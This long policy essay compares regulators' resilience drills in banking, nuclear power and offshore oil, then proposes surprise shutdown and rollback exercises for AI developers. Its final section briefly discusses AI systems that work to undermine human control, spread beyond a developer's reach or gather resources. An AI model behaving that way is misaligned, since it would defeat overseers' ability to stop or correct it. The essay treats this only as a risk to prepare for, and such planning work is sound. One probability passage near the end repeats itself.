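The test had no pass mark and no direct effect on capital. The ECB said beforehand that the results would not change its Pillar 2 guidance, the capital it recommends each bank hold above the binding requirements. Supervisors gave each bank private feedback and used the findings in their annual review of its risks. That review could still raise a bank's binding requirement if the weaknesses were serious, so banks had some reason to worry.

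The ECB runs tests on special topics, such as the cyber test, only in years without an EU-wide capital test. It chose geopolitical risk as the topic for 2026.

### More spending and slower recoveries

Abidi and colleagues used the test to study whether scrutiny alone can change what banks do. Using confidential data on 96 of the banks, they classified half as "laggards", which had spent less on cybersecurity in 2020 and 2021 than their characteristics would predict. They compared how the two groups' spending changed after the March 2023 announcement.

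With the other banks' average spending before the announcement set at 100, the laggards' average rose from about 53 to 105, while the other banks' rose to 115. After adjusting for differences such as size and profitability, the study estimates that the announcement raised laggards' spending by about 81% relative to the other banks. Most of the effect came from the banks that had been furthest behind.

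The test is a plausible cause, but there are others. The EU had adopted a major law on banks' digital resilience in December 2022, three months before the announcement, and banks that were behind had more to do to comply. Some of the laggards may also have spent unusually little for two years and been about to spend more anyway. Abidi and colleagues found no sign that the groups' trends differed before the announcement, but they had only three earlier years of data.

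Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the effect to close supervision, because laggards spent much more where supervisors later found serious weaknesses or doubted the bank's answers. But that scrutiny took place in 2024 and the extra spending began in 2023, so the explanation works only if banks expected the scrutiny. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, a shorter account of the research, argues that the "credible prospect" of a detailed examination was enough to prompt the spending.

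The spending did not clearly make banks recover faster. Across the sample, the average time to recover fully from real incidents was 48% longer in 2023 and 2024 than in 2019 to 2021. It rose by 42% at the laggards and 56% at the other banks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Abidi and colleagues suggest that attacks had become more sophisticated, and a few very long outages could also have pushed up the average. Losses from successful attacks fell by more than half, so banks may have become better at limiting the damage. Since a larger budget is poor evidence of faster recovery, a regulator that wants to know whether recovery has improved still has to time it.

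### The Bank of England's impact tolerance

The ECB asked banks to meet their own recovery objectives, while the Bank of England starts from how much disruption the financial system can stand. An impact tolerance is the longest disruption to an important service that a firm may allow. MoneyAge's *Banks to be subjected to ‘cyber stress tests’* reports that the Bank introduced the tolerance as a standard for how long services such as payments could take to recover.

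The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets a tolerance for payments and settlement, the step in which money and securities change hands. Such a tolerance can be stricter than a bank's own target, because a bank may choose a target its existing systems can meet.

The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test in which the Bank asked firms to model a disruption to a retail payments scheme that left data unreliable. One lesson was that firms should plan to reduce the harm to customers, for example by lending them money, as well as looking for another way to deliver the payments. The committee revised its tolerance based on the test.

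The 2024 test concerned wholesale services, which banks and other financial firms provide to one another. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that the test had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. The suspected attack is useful because staff have to decide whether to interrupt a service before they know anything is wrong.

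The Bank published its latest findings in July 2025. Firms modelled scenarios well and had mature response plans, but they did not fully understand the impact tolerance or how a disruption at one firm could destabilise the financial system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) adds that some wholesale payments are so complex and specialised that customers may be unable to move them to another provider. A planned fallback may therefore not exist for these customers.

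The Bank also wanted firms to think more carefully about disconnection. A firm that suspects an attack on a payment system may disconnect to protect itself, but if many firms do so, they may cause the wider disruption they fear. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, clarified how its rules on fair treatment apply when a firm gives priority to the payments that matter most for financial stability.

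No firm had to restore anything in either test. Participants supplied data and modelled the effects, and in the 2024 test, which was voluntary, they also discussed their responses in workshops. Both tests were closer to tabletop exercises than to functional drills, and they can't show whether a firm would stay within its tolerance. The Bank launched another test in April 2026, on the failure of a cloud provider, and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027.

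### Secret attacks on live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires another kind of test, called threat-led penetration testing. Specialists attack a financial firm's live systems with the methods of real criminals or hostile states, and the staff defending those systems don't know it is a test. The firms covered, which include the most important banks, must run these tests at least every three years, though a supervisor can ask for more or fewer.

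*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and proposes which important functions to include, and the public authority in charge checks the proposal. An outside company spends about four weeks studying the bank's weak points and its likely attackers. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags.

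If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, provided the authority agrees. This lets them examine the bank's inner defences without spending months on the outer ones. Testers who reach a flag this way haven't shown that a real attacker could have got there unaided, so the test report needs to record any help.

#### Who knows?

Only the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the company that studied the threats and the authority should know about the test. Where possible, they refer to it by a code name. The Commission reasons that security staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

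If the defenders notice the attack, the control team finds out and can stop their response from escalating too far, for example by stepping in before they disconnect a payment system. That protects customers, but the test may then end just before the most difficult decision.

The bank has some warning. Its control team comments on the draft threat report, so it knows roughly what the attack will involve, and everyone can work out that a test is due about every three years. Secrecy depends on a few senior employees who may want their bank to do well. The authority's test managers follow every stage, which makes it harder for the control team to warn colleagues.

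#### Who measures, and what happens to the results?

The testers and the defenders write reports, then replay the attack together step by step so that the defenders can see what they missed. The authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses. Supervisors use the test summary and the plan in their regular work.

The regulation presents the test as a learning experience and strongly encourages authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same bank during the test. Staff may find it easier to be frank about failures with someone who isn't also judging the bank. Some banks may use their own employees as testers, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. The large banks supervised by the ECB must always use outsiders, according to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

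Britain has a similar programme, CBEST, which tests firms' protection, detection and response (Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*). CBEST attacks real defences, whereas the British cyber stress tests model how a disruption would spread.

### Rehearsing a bank's failure

The EU's Single Resolution Board plans for the failure of the euro area's largest banks and asks them to practise their part. One common plan is a bail-in, in which authorities cancel some of a failing bank's debts or convert them into shares, so that investors bear the losses and customers can keep using the bank.

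To make this work over a weekend, the bank has to list its debts accurately and very quickly. It can practise with its real records and measure how long the list takes and how many errors it contains. It can also rehearse the order of decisions and the announcements to investors. But nobody can cancel a real investor's bond as an exercise, so the final step can only be simulated.

The bank usually runs the exercise itself and reports the results to the board, so the first measurement of its performance is its own. It also knows the plan it is rehearsing. These exercises are good at finding missing data and unclear responsibilities, but they are weak evidence of how the bank would cope if it failed in a way the plan did not cover.

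### Surprise or recovery, but not both

| Exercise | What the firm does | Who measures it | Can it prepare for the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB test, 2024 | 28 banks restore systems; the ECB has not specified whether on live systems or copies | The bank provides evidence and supervisors visit | Yes, with an outline about six months ahead |
| Bank of England tests, 2022 and 2024 | Models a disruption; restores nothing | Firms supply data to the Bank | Unknown; the Bank hasn't stated how much notice it gave |
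| DORA testing | Defends live systems against a simulated attack | Testers and defenders report; the authority follows each stage | The defenders can't, but a few managers know |
| Resolution practice runs | Produces real data and rehearses decisions; cancels no debts | Mainly the bank, which reports to the board | Yes |

The ECB's test required a real recovery but gave banks months of warning. DORA testing surprises the defenders, but the testers are not allowed to deliberately interrupt an important function, so the bank has no outage to recover from. None of these programmes requires a bank to restore a live service without advance warning.

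### Cost and danger

These exercises take a lot of work. KPMG estimates that a typical bank needed hundreds of hours just to answer the ECB's questions and collect the evidence, much of it from the suppliers that often run core banking systems. A DORA test takes testers months. The ECB limited the burden by asking only about a quarter of the banks to actually recover their systems, and DORA authorities can exempt firms for which a test isn't justified.

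The European Banking Federation's *Stress test reaffirms the need for close cooperation between banks and supervisors* (2024) said that the ECB's exercise had produced "valuable learnings". The federation lobbies for banks and has reasons to be polite to their supervisor, but it could easily have complained about the cost.

The danger to live systems is a more serious objection. The Commission acknowledges in its regulation that a test could crash a critical system or lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. The control team must therefore assess the risks beforehand, including those to other firms and to financial stability, and review the possible impacts throughout the test.

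The regulation also restricts who may attack a bank and how. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two further testers with two years' experience each, and insurance against misconduct and negligence. A bank can hire less experienced testers only in exceptional circumstances, and must then take other measures to reduce the risk. Testers may not destroy equipment without permission, make uncontrolled changes to data or enter systems outside the agreed scope. Their tools need kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test. Afterwards, they must remove any malicious software they installed, tell the bank which accounts they broke into and securely delete the passwords they collected.

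Because the test is kept secret from defenders, they may believe the attack is real and shut down an important system or damage data while trying to stop it. The regulation lists this among the risks that the control team must consider. The control team can stop the defenders only if it learns of their plans in time.

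## Nuclear and oil-spill drills graded by US regulators

The bank exercises either gave firms months to prepare or surprised them without making them recover anything. American regulators in two other industries have tried different combinations. Of the four things a regulator can hide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hides the scenario from most participants when it has power plants respond to simulated accidents, though everyone knows the date. The Coast Guard and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, hide the date. They arrive without warning and tell an oil company to respond to an imaginary spill.

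### The two-yearly nuclear exercise

Every American nuclear plant must exercise its emergency plan every two years. The regulation, as quoted in the Federal Register (2005), requires the exercise to test procedures, emergency equipment, communications and the system for warning the public, and to make sure staff know their duties. NRC inspectors assess the plant's operator, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the state and local authorities, which would have to close roads and evacuate residents. The NRC publishes a schedule of these exercises, and its emergency staff typically take part in four full-scale ones a year.

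The operator writes the scenario together with state and local agencies, according to the NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011). The staff who have to respond normally don't see it beforehand. For a different kind of nuclear facility, a rule in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, requires the operator to keep the scenario from most participants and requires people with no direct responsibility for carrying out the plan to review the exercise. But some of the operator's employees always know the full scenario, much like the control team in a bank's DORA test.

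The real reactor keeps running during the exercise. The control room crew works in a simulator, a replica of the control room where a computer calculates what each gauge would show. If the crew opens a valve, the simulated pressure falls. Elsewhere, exercise staff called controllers supply the injects by hand. A technician sent to measure radiation outside the fence carries a real instrument, which gives normal readings, so a controller tells her what it would read in the simulated accident.

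Evaluators concentrate on a few decisions by plant staff. Staff must choose the right emergency level on the four-level scale American plants use, which runs from an unusual event to a general emergency, and advise the authorities whether nearby residents should stay indoors or leave. They must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, according to the NRC.

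The oversight system that the NRC introduced in 2000 includes a performance indicator for these decisions: the percentage of classifications, notifications and recommendations that a plant's staff got right, and on time, in drills and exercises over the previous two years. A plant that falls below 90% gets closer attention from the NRC. The indicator covers many drills instead of a single day, but a high percentage means less if the drills are easy or staff already know how the accident will unfold.

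A failure can lead to another exercise, which provides much better evidence that the problem was fixed than a letter promising more training. Under a FEMA rule republished by CustomsMobile, a state with weaknesses must amend its plan or take other measures, such as a remedial exercise, to show that it has corrected them. The NRC can also require a plant to repeat an exercise that did not test its plan satisfactorily.

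### Learning to expect a disaster

By the 2000s, staff at many plants could guess most of what would happen. The NRC found that almost every two-yearly scenario had the same features:

- the staff could not bring the accident under control before radioactive material escaped
- the escape began only after the plant had declared a general emergency, the highest level
- the emergency moved up the scale one level at a time
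- the escape stopped before the exercise ended.

The NRC judged the scenarios' timing improbable for a real accident. It also thought the building around the reactor was unlikely to fail intermittently, as it typically did in the scenarios.

The NRC (2012) reported that people at the plants and in local government had grown so used to evacuation scenarios that they chose a response well before the facts could justify it. The NRC called this problem "negative training" because the exercises were teaching a response that could do harm. In an unnecessary evacuation, people can die in road accidents while leaving homes that were never at risk.

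This could happen without a leaked scenario because operators designed the exercises to demonstrate every important function in ways evaluators could easily assess. A large release of radiation gives every participant something to do, but if the crew stops the accident early, the local authorities have no evacuation to organise and FEMA has little to evaluate. An exercise that is easy to grade can therefore prepare people poorly for a real emergency.

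A regulator of AI developers would also be tempted to end every drill in a shutdown, because an examiner can time a shutdown. If every drill ends that way, staff may learn to shut down a model on weak evidence. Some alerts in an exercise should turn out to be harmless, or to require only restricting a few accounts, and the examiner should count an unnecessary shutdown as a mistake.

### The 2011 rule

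In June 2006 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to develop scenarios with outcomes ranging from little or no release to a large one. The final rule came out in November 2011. The NRC made the rule partly because existing regulations did not directly allow it to dictate the content of a scenario. Plants had volunteered to practise for armed attacks, for example, but the NRC could not make them continue.

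The rule requires each plant to vary its scenarios over an eight-year cycle. During that time the exercises have to include:

- an attack on the plant
- an accident with no release, or one too small to require any action by the public
- an emergency that starts at one of the two highest levels or reaches it quickly
- damage to large areas of the plant by fire or explosion
- outside responders working with the plant's own staff.

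The attack shows why variety matters, because it makes some of the usual responses dangerous. In an ordinary accident, staff gather at assembly points and the emergency team reports to its usual offices. During an attack, a crowd at an assembly point is a target, and the team may be unable to reach its offices. Repair crews may face locked doors or areas that the police have not yet secured. A team could pass many ordinary exercises without having to solve these problems.

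But the new requirements are also somewhat predictable. A plant holds only four of these exercises in eight years. If the first three all involved a release, staff can work out that the fourth probably won't. The operator can make the exercises harder to predict by combining several elements in one exercise, or by repeating an element before the cycle ends. A regulator that chose the scenarios itself could draw them at random and allow repeats, though a particular element might then not come up for a long time.

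The requirements may soon change again. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) that covers emergency preparedness (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). It was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor rules under the same presidential order. That change concerned the use of test data from government reactor projects (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

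### Mock attacks and advance notice

The NRC also tests a plant's armed guards by sending a team of mock attackers against them. By law, these exercises must take place at least once every three years and should simulate realistic threats as far as practicable, according to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

A mock attack would be hard to hold without warning. A guard with a loaded weapon could kill an actor mistaken for a real attacker, and the plant still needs its usual protection while some of its guards take part. But a plant that knows the date can strengthen its defences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2003 that plants had used more defenders in these exercises than on a normal day. A successful defence therefore did not show how well the usual night shift would have done.

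Operators already get notice of the mock attack, and they will soon have more influence over it. In April 2026 the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that, each operator will run the exercise while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the attackers' target, but the operator will have a say in the planning. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that this would make the exercises more realistic because operators "know their facilities better than we do".

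Groom is probably right about the buildings, since an operator knows which doors and fences are weak. But that knowledge would also help the operator pick an attack its guards can handle, and the employees planning the attack would be the guards' colleagues. The law requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The NRC reduces them somewhat by choosing the target, but would reduce them more by also choosing the route and timing.

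The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" for the result, because Groom believes they encouraged both sides to think about winning instead of learning. Staff may well be more open about mistakes without a grade, but the public will find it harder to tell how often the defence failed.

### Oil-spill exercises without warning

Operators of ships, fuel terminals and offshore platforms need plans for cleaning up oil spills, and US regulators can make them carry out part of a plan without notice. The Clean Water Act and national exercise guidelines require the Coast Guard to spot-check port facilities at random, according to FreightWaves' *Coast Guard conducts oil spill response test in Tampa*. BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020) cites the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 as the basis for the agency's offshore programme. An officer in Guam compared the exercises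 to "pop quizzes" after one at a fuel company's site in May 2024, according to the U.S. Coast Guard.

In a Coast Guard exercise, the operator has to alert the right people and get equipment into the water. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) gives a facility that handles ordinary floating oils one hour to put containment boom, a floating barrier that stops oil from spreading, in place. Skimmers, which lift oil off the surface, and tanks to store what they collect must follow within two hours. An operator that brings the equipment to the quay but doesn't put it in the water gets no credit for that part of the exercise.

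The Coast Guard treats the deadlines as planning criteria, not performance standards, so its local units can allow extra time if conditions on the day justify it. Allowances for fog or heavy port traffic are sensible, but without the actual times and the reasons for each allowance, nobody can tell whether an operator that passed needed one hour or two.

#### A surprise with familiar content

An operator can know in advance most of what the Coast Guard will ask it to do. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018* (2017) limits the exercises to an "average most probable discharge", meaning the small spills that happen most often. For a port facility, federal rules cap this at 50 barrels. A terminal that stores hundreds of thousands of barrels can therefore pass without showing that it could handle a ruptured tank.

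The same instructions forbid local units from running several exercises at once to strain a spill contractor. Many operators may rely on the same contractor's boats and crews. They could all pass drills held in separate months and still be unable to get help if a storm damaged several terminals on the same day. The Coast Guard said it has no authority to test for this. AI developers that rent computers from the same cloud company could have a similar problem if they all needed its engineers at once.

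The U.S. Coast Guard also took years to add a known risk to its permitted scenarios. Some heavy oils sink, so boom and skimmers on the surface are of little use. The Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY19* (2018) barred units from testing responses to such spills until it had written a policy on them. Some units had asked to run these tests because the responses are so complex. By January 2026, the Coast Guard had issued guidance for exercises at facilities that handle these oils.

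Even the date of an unannounced exercise is partly predictable. Coast Guard regulations normally exempt an operator from another unannounced exercise for at least three years after it takes part in one. Coast Guard units with more than 12 facilities choose among them according to risk, but smaller units rotate through theirs. In a port with 12 facilities and four exercises a year, one rotation takes three years, so a manager who has waited almost that long can expect an exercise soon.

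The 2026 instructions require about 140 exercises a year nationwide, with one to four at almost every unit. Units should spread them over the year to see operators respond in winter as well as summer.

### What BSEE found by arriving unannounced

BSEE's exercises are harder to predict. BSEE ran 14 in 2018 and 14 in 2019, choosing operators partly by their accident history, past performance and recent changes to their plans. Eleven of the 28 were full-scale exercises with equipment deployed, and the rest were functional exercises. Seven involved an uncontrolled blowout of a well on the seabed, a far more demanding scenario than a small spill at a quay. Some exercises lasted several days.

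The most useful discovery may have been that some members of the response teams let the first emergency call go to voicemail because they didn't recognise the number and assumed it was spam. BSEE recommended other ways to alert them besides a direct call. An announced exercise would probably have missed this problem, since people expecting an emergency call tend to answer it.

BSEE also found faults that had little to do with surprise. During a simulated power cut, one operator could not use its remotely operated underwater vehicle to operate the blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals a well, because the vehicle had no independent power supply. Unexpectedly shallow water interfered with the equipment listed in another operator's plan. In scenarios with older wells, some teams struggled to find accurate records. A careful reader of a written plan might have noticed the missing power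 supply, but the water depth was much easier to discover by taking the equipment to the site.

In several large exercises, operators mistook BSEE's evaluators for officials playing a part in the scenario, which caused delays and made it harder for the operators to respond well. BSEE decided to keep the roles of evaluator, player and controller separate and considered giving its staff vests or badges. When an examiner's mistake delays a response, the record of the exercise has to show it, or the operator will be blamed.

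BSEE also postponed one equipment deployment in 2019 because of the weather. This was right for the crews' safety, but a real spill could happen in the same weather, and the exercise could not test how the operator would cope.

### How many operators pass?

The public record does not make clear how often operators fall short in these drills. The Coast Guard's annual instructions set targets for the number of exercises but contain no pass rates. BSEE's report sorts its observations into successes and lessons without saying how many operators each one applied to. Outsiders can learn that some calls went to voicemail, but not how many. As with the ECB's cyber test, publishing only totals would not identify any participant.

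The Coast Guard's targets may also have given its own officers a reason to be lenient. In 2017 and 2018 it told units that it reported exercises "conducted and successfully completed" to the Department of Homeland Security as a measure of performance, and that missing the target was unsatisfactory. A unit that failed an operator late in the year could have ended up one exercise short of its target. There is no evidence that officers passed anyone for this reason, but regulators, like firms, can optimize for the measure they are judged by. The 2026 instructions no longer mention success when describing the measure.

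However, they don't count an exercise towards a unit's target if the unit is retesting an operator that failed earlier that year. This stops a unit from meeting its target by testing one weak operator four times. But it also gives a busy unit no credit for the most important visit it could make, which is to check whether the operator has fixed the problem.

The instructions do not specify who pays for an exercise. The operator has to provide the boats, boom and crews, usually through a contractor, so industry does much of the work. The Coast Guard asks its units to hold joint exercises with other agencies where possible, partly to reduce that burden.

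### Hidden content or a hidden date?

| | Nuclear emergency exercise | Coast Guard oil-spill exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | On a published schedule | Unannounced, though rotation and exemptions offer clues |
| Scenario | Hidden from most participants | A small spill, with known equipment requirements |
| Who designs it | The operator, with state and local agencies | The Coast Guard |
| What is real | Staff, decisions and communications; the reactor is simulated | Staff, calls, boom and skimmers; the oil is imaginary |
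| Main time limit | 15 minutes to notify the authorities | One hour for boom, two for skimmers, with some leeway |
| After a failure | Corrections, and possibly a remedial exercise | A repeat is possible but doesn't count towards the unit's target |

Hiding a drill's date can reveal an unanswered telephone, an outdated contact list or a boat that is away for repairs. But the Coast Guard tells a terminal's staff that there has been a spill, so they don't have to work that out for themselves. Hiding the scenario tests that kind of judgement, because a nuclear crew has to work out what is happening from gauges and reports. However, the crew knows the date in advance, so everyone is rested and expects something to go wrong.

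### Do the results predict a real response?

There is very little direct evidence that nuclear or oil-spill drills improve the response to real emergencies. Serious accidents at American nuclear plants are so rare that nobody can compare a plant's drill grades with its record in real emergencies. The NRC acknowledges that calculations of a plant's accident risk normally leave out the emergency response, so they don't measure how much good preparation helps.

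The indirect evidence shows that exercises can miss important weaknesses even when the results are good. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed how every plant site would respond to an attack, after plants and local authorities had done well in graded exercises for many years. The department often found gaps in local authorities' planning for staff and equipment. Under some plans, the same police officers could be needed to direct traffic during an evacuation and to help defend the plant. Officers who might have done either job well in an exercise could not have done both at once.

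Public warning systems had a similar weakness. The exercises are supposed to test them, yet storms, faulty software changes and power cuts have briefly deprived plants of all or much of their ability to warn the public. The August 2003 blackout across the northeastern United States cut power to sirens, and the NRC did not require them to have backup power at the time. A siren working in an exercise on a normal day was no evidence that it would work in a blackout, when an accident at the plant might also be more likely.

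BSEE's findings apply more directly to a real emergency, at least for the first few minutes. Somebody who ignores a call from an unknown number during an unannounced exercise would probably ignore it during a spill too, because the two calls look the same. The later stages are harder to judge, since an exercise has no spreading oil or injured workers, and the crew can stop in bad weather.

The Coast Guard is in a better position than the NRC to find out how well its exercises predict real responses, because small oil spills are common and operators have to report them. The Coast Guard could compare how quickly an operator deployed boom in an exercise and in its next real spill. It would need to record both times instead of only whether the operator passed.

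## How a regulator could run an exercise at an AI developer

A regulator that wanted AI developers to prove they can shut down or roll back a model could borrow from several existing tests.

| Test | Who writes the scenario | What is secret | Does the firm act? | Who measures | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | The Fed | The market shock date; until 2025, also the scenario and most of the model | No | The Fed | A larger capital buffer |
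| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test, 2002–2008 | Congress and OFHEO | Nothing in the test itself | No | OFHEO, using the companies' data | Classification as undercapitalized |
| EU-wide bank stress test | European authorities | The banks' models | No | The banks, with checks by supervisors | Possibly a higher capital requirement |
| ECB cyber test, 2024 | The ECB | Little; banks had an outline six months ahead | Yes, at 28 of 109 banks | The banks, with visits by supervisors | Private feedback; no pass mark |
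| DORA testing | Outside specialists and a small team at the bank | The whole test, from the defenders | Yes, but with no outage | Testers and defenders, while the authority follows | A plan to fix weaknesses |
| Nuclear emergency exercise | The operator, with local agencies | The scenario, from most participants | Yes, with a simulated reactor | The NRC and FEMA | Corrections, possibly a repeat |
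| Coast Guard oil-spill exercise | The Coast Guard | The date | Yes, with real equipment | The Coast Guard | Possibly a repeat |

### What carries over to AI

The capital tests are the least useful here, because a regulator can time a shutdown instead of calculating how long it would take. But they show that pass marks go out of date and that a firm shouldn't be the only one measuring its own performance. The other tests supply most of the exercise's features: a real recovery, an undisclosed date and scenario, and a small team that can stop the test before it does damage.

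A regulator could keep both the date and the scenario of an AI exercise secret, because hundreds of local officials don't need to keep a day free for it. Software is also easier to run exercises on than a reactor or an oil terminal, because a developer can build a second copy of its system for practice, or stop a model for one customer in a hundred without the rest noticing. But AI systems change quickly. Nuclear plants vary their scenarios over eight years, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times in a single year.

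Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a bank-style regime for the AI systems that developers use internally. He acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in places, since no central bank can step in after an AI system has spread, and nobody can audit a model's capability the way they audit a balance sheet. He also concedes that a critic might think his proposed scores only look rigorous and so give false assurance. A measured shutdown time is harder to dismiss than a score, but it would also give false assurance if the drill were easy.

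Others have already proposed parts of an exercise. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control, much as it prepares for terrorism and pandemics. RAND recommended in 2025 that developers set escalation procedures and train regularly to check that they work. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior US national security officials who meet to recommend a response to an AI crisis. They practise the government's decision but don't shut down any system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have held emergency exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and a tabletop exercise would presumably count.

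The design below is new and combines such proposals with the practices in the table. No regulator is known to have tried it, and its numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

### The power to order a drill

California, New York and the EU require developers to report AI incidents, but as the nonprofit The Future Society puts it, "reporting is not response". The American bills and recommendations would give officials power to act in a real emergency, but would not clearly let them order a practice exercise.

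*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by a group of British MPs, would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Rules on those powers would have to cover "regular emergency exercises", to make sure data centres could receive a shutdown order safely and carry it out. They would also have to cover secure communication channels and a review before a data centre restarted. Breaking the rules would be an offence.

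The amendment puts these duties on data centre operators, who can cut the power but can't roll a model back. A similar duty on developers would cover rollback. MPs debated the amendment on June 16 alongside another new clause, which would have made providers of essential and digital services test their systems regularly and give the regulator the results on request, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). That clause let firms choose the test. The British government has since rejected calls for a kill switch.

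A workable law would let the regulator do at least the following:

- order an exercise without notice
- watch it from inside the company
- collect data directly from the developer's cloud partners
- publish the result and order a repeat.

It should also protect the developer from claims by customers whose contracts promise uninterrupted service. Otherwise, lawyers would argue over liability before every drill.

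The regulator could begin before such a law passes. Mehta suggests a voluntary pilot that a legislature could later make mandatory. Companies have already offered some of the access a pilot would need. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Evaluators with this access could watch a shutdown closely, but they would have no authority to order one, and a company can withdraw the access.

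### Which systems the exercise covers

Before any drill, the developer would give the regulator a list of every place where its models run, including cloud partners, internal tools, test environments and saved versions from training. California's unsuccessful bill SB 1047 is a useful guide to what the list should cover. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the bill would have required developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a training run, the model and every derivative under their control. The bill would also have required them to state in advance when they would do so.

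The examiner can also test the list. One or two engineers, sworn to secrecy, could help the examiner start a harmless extra copy of the model in an out-of-the-way part of the company's system to see whether the shutdown team finds it. OpenAI's forgotten checkpoint in July 2026 is a good reason to try this.

The exercise would not cover copies of an AI system that the developer cannot reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, and separately lists measures for tracking systems that have spread and stopping them from gathering resources. The exercise would therefore test the easier part of the problem, though the events of 2026 suggest that companies still find this part hard.

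### A public list and a sealed draw

The regulator would publish a list of, say, 20 types of scenario and draw three at random for each company every year. The company would know the types but not which ones it will face, or details such as the hour, the product and which managers are out of reach. The entries might include these:

| Scenario type | A good response |
|---|---|
| Agents copy customers' passwords | Stop the model and roll back |
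| A new version gives dangerous advice about drug doses | Roll back |
| The last two versions share a serious fault | Shut down, or go back further |
| An outsider runs the model with stolen credentials | Withdraw the credentials and keep serving everyone else |
| A caller claiming to be an official demands a shutdown | Check the caller's identity before acting |
| An alarming alert comes from an authorised security test | Investigate and leave the service running |
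| The operators' own accounts stop working | Use emergency access or call the cloud partner |

The list includes false alarms and narrower faults to avoid the "negative training" that the NRC found at nuclear plants. It also needs to cover both automatic and human decisions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, and deliberate, authorised escalation against a system that works to undermine human control. The paper mostly addresses catastrophes that extend far beyond one company, but the distinction is useful in a drill. An examiner would check that a circuit breaker trips without anyone's help and that an escalation reaches someone with the authority to approve it.

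*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The scenarios could be widely available while the plans stayed confidential. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. An examiner could then compare what staff did in a drill with what their company had filed months earlier.

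The random draw and its seal are additions to Mengesha's proposal. Another agency could hold the sealed result until the day of the exercise, which would protect the company as well as the public. Mehta warns that a powerful regulator might punish companies that have fallen out of political favour, and a regulator that picked scenarios freely could give those companies the worst ones.

#### How much would a narrow rehearsal help?

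Suppose a company has rehearsed only 8 of the 20 types. The chance that all three draws are types it has rehearsed is

8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 ≈ 4.9%

Suppose the regulator draws three scenario types at random from a list of 20, and a company has practised eight of the 20. There is about a 95% chance that the company will face at least one type it hasn't practised. The chance that it has practised all three is about 32% if it has rehearsed 14 types, and about 72% if it has rehearsed 18. The regulator should put all 20 types back before the next year's draw, because otherwise companies could rule out the ones they had already faced.

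The calculation depends on the quality of the list. If 15 of the 20 types are versions of the same software fault, a company can prepare for most of them at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also points out that preparing for unknown future incidents is difficult. The regulator could add one scenario a year from outside the list and publish what it learned without counting the result as a pass or a fail.

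### Small drills, a full rehearsal and a live rollback

No single exercise can be both complete and safe for customers, so the programme would combine three.

Small drills would happen perhaps once a month, without warning. Engineers would stop the model, or roll back to the earlier version, for about 1% of traffic in one region. These drills would reveal broken commands and unanswered phones, but not a shortage of chips.

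**A full rehearsal** would take place once a year on a copy of the production system, with the same software, traffic controls and monitoring but simulated customers. The examiner could run tests that would be reckless on the live service, such as locking out the operators, feeding them false logs or shutting down every internal tool at once. The copy would probably be smaller than the real system, so the company would have to list the differences. The examiner could also run one of the monthly drills on both systems and compare the times. If a command takes two minutes on the copy and nine on the live service, the other times measured in the rehearsal are probably too short as well.

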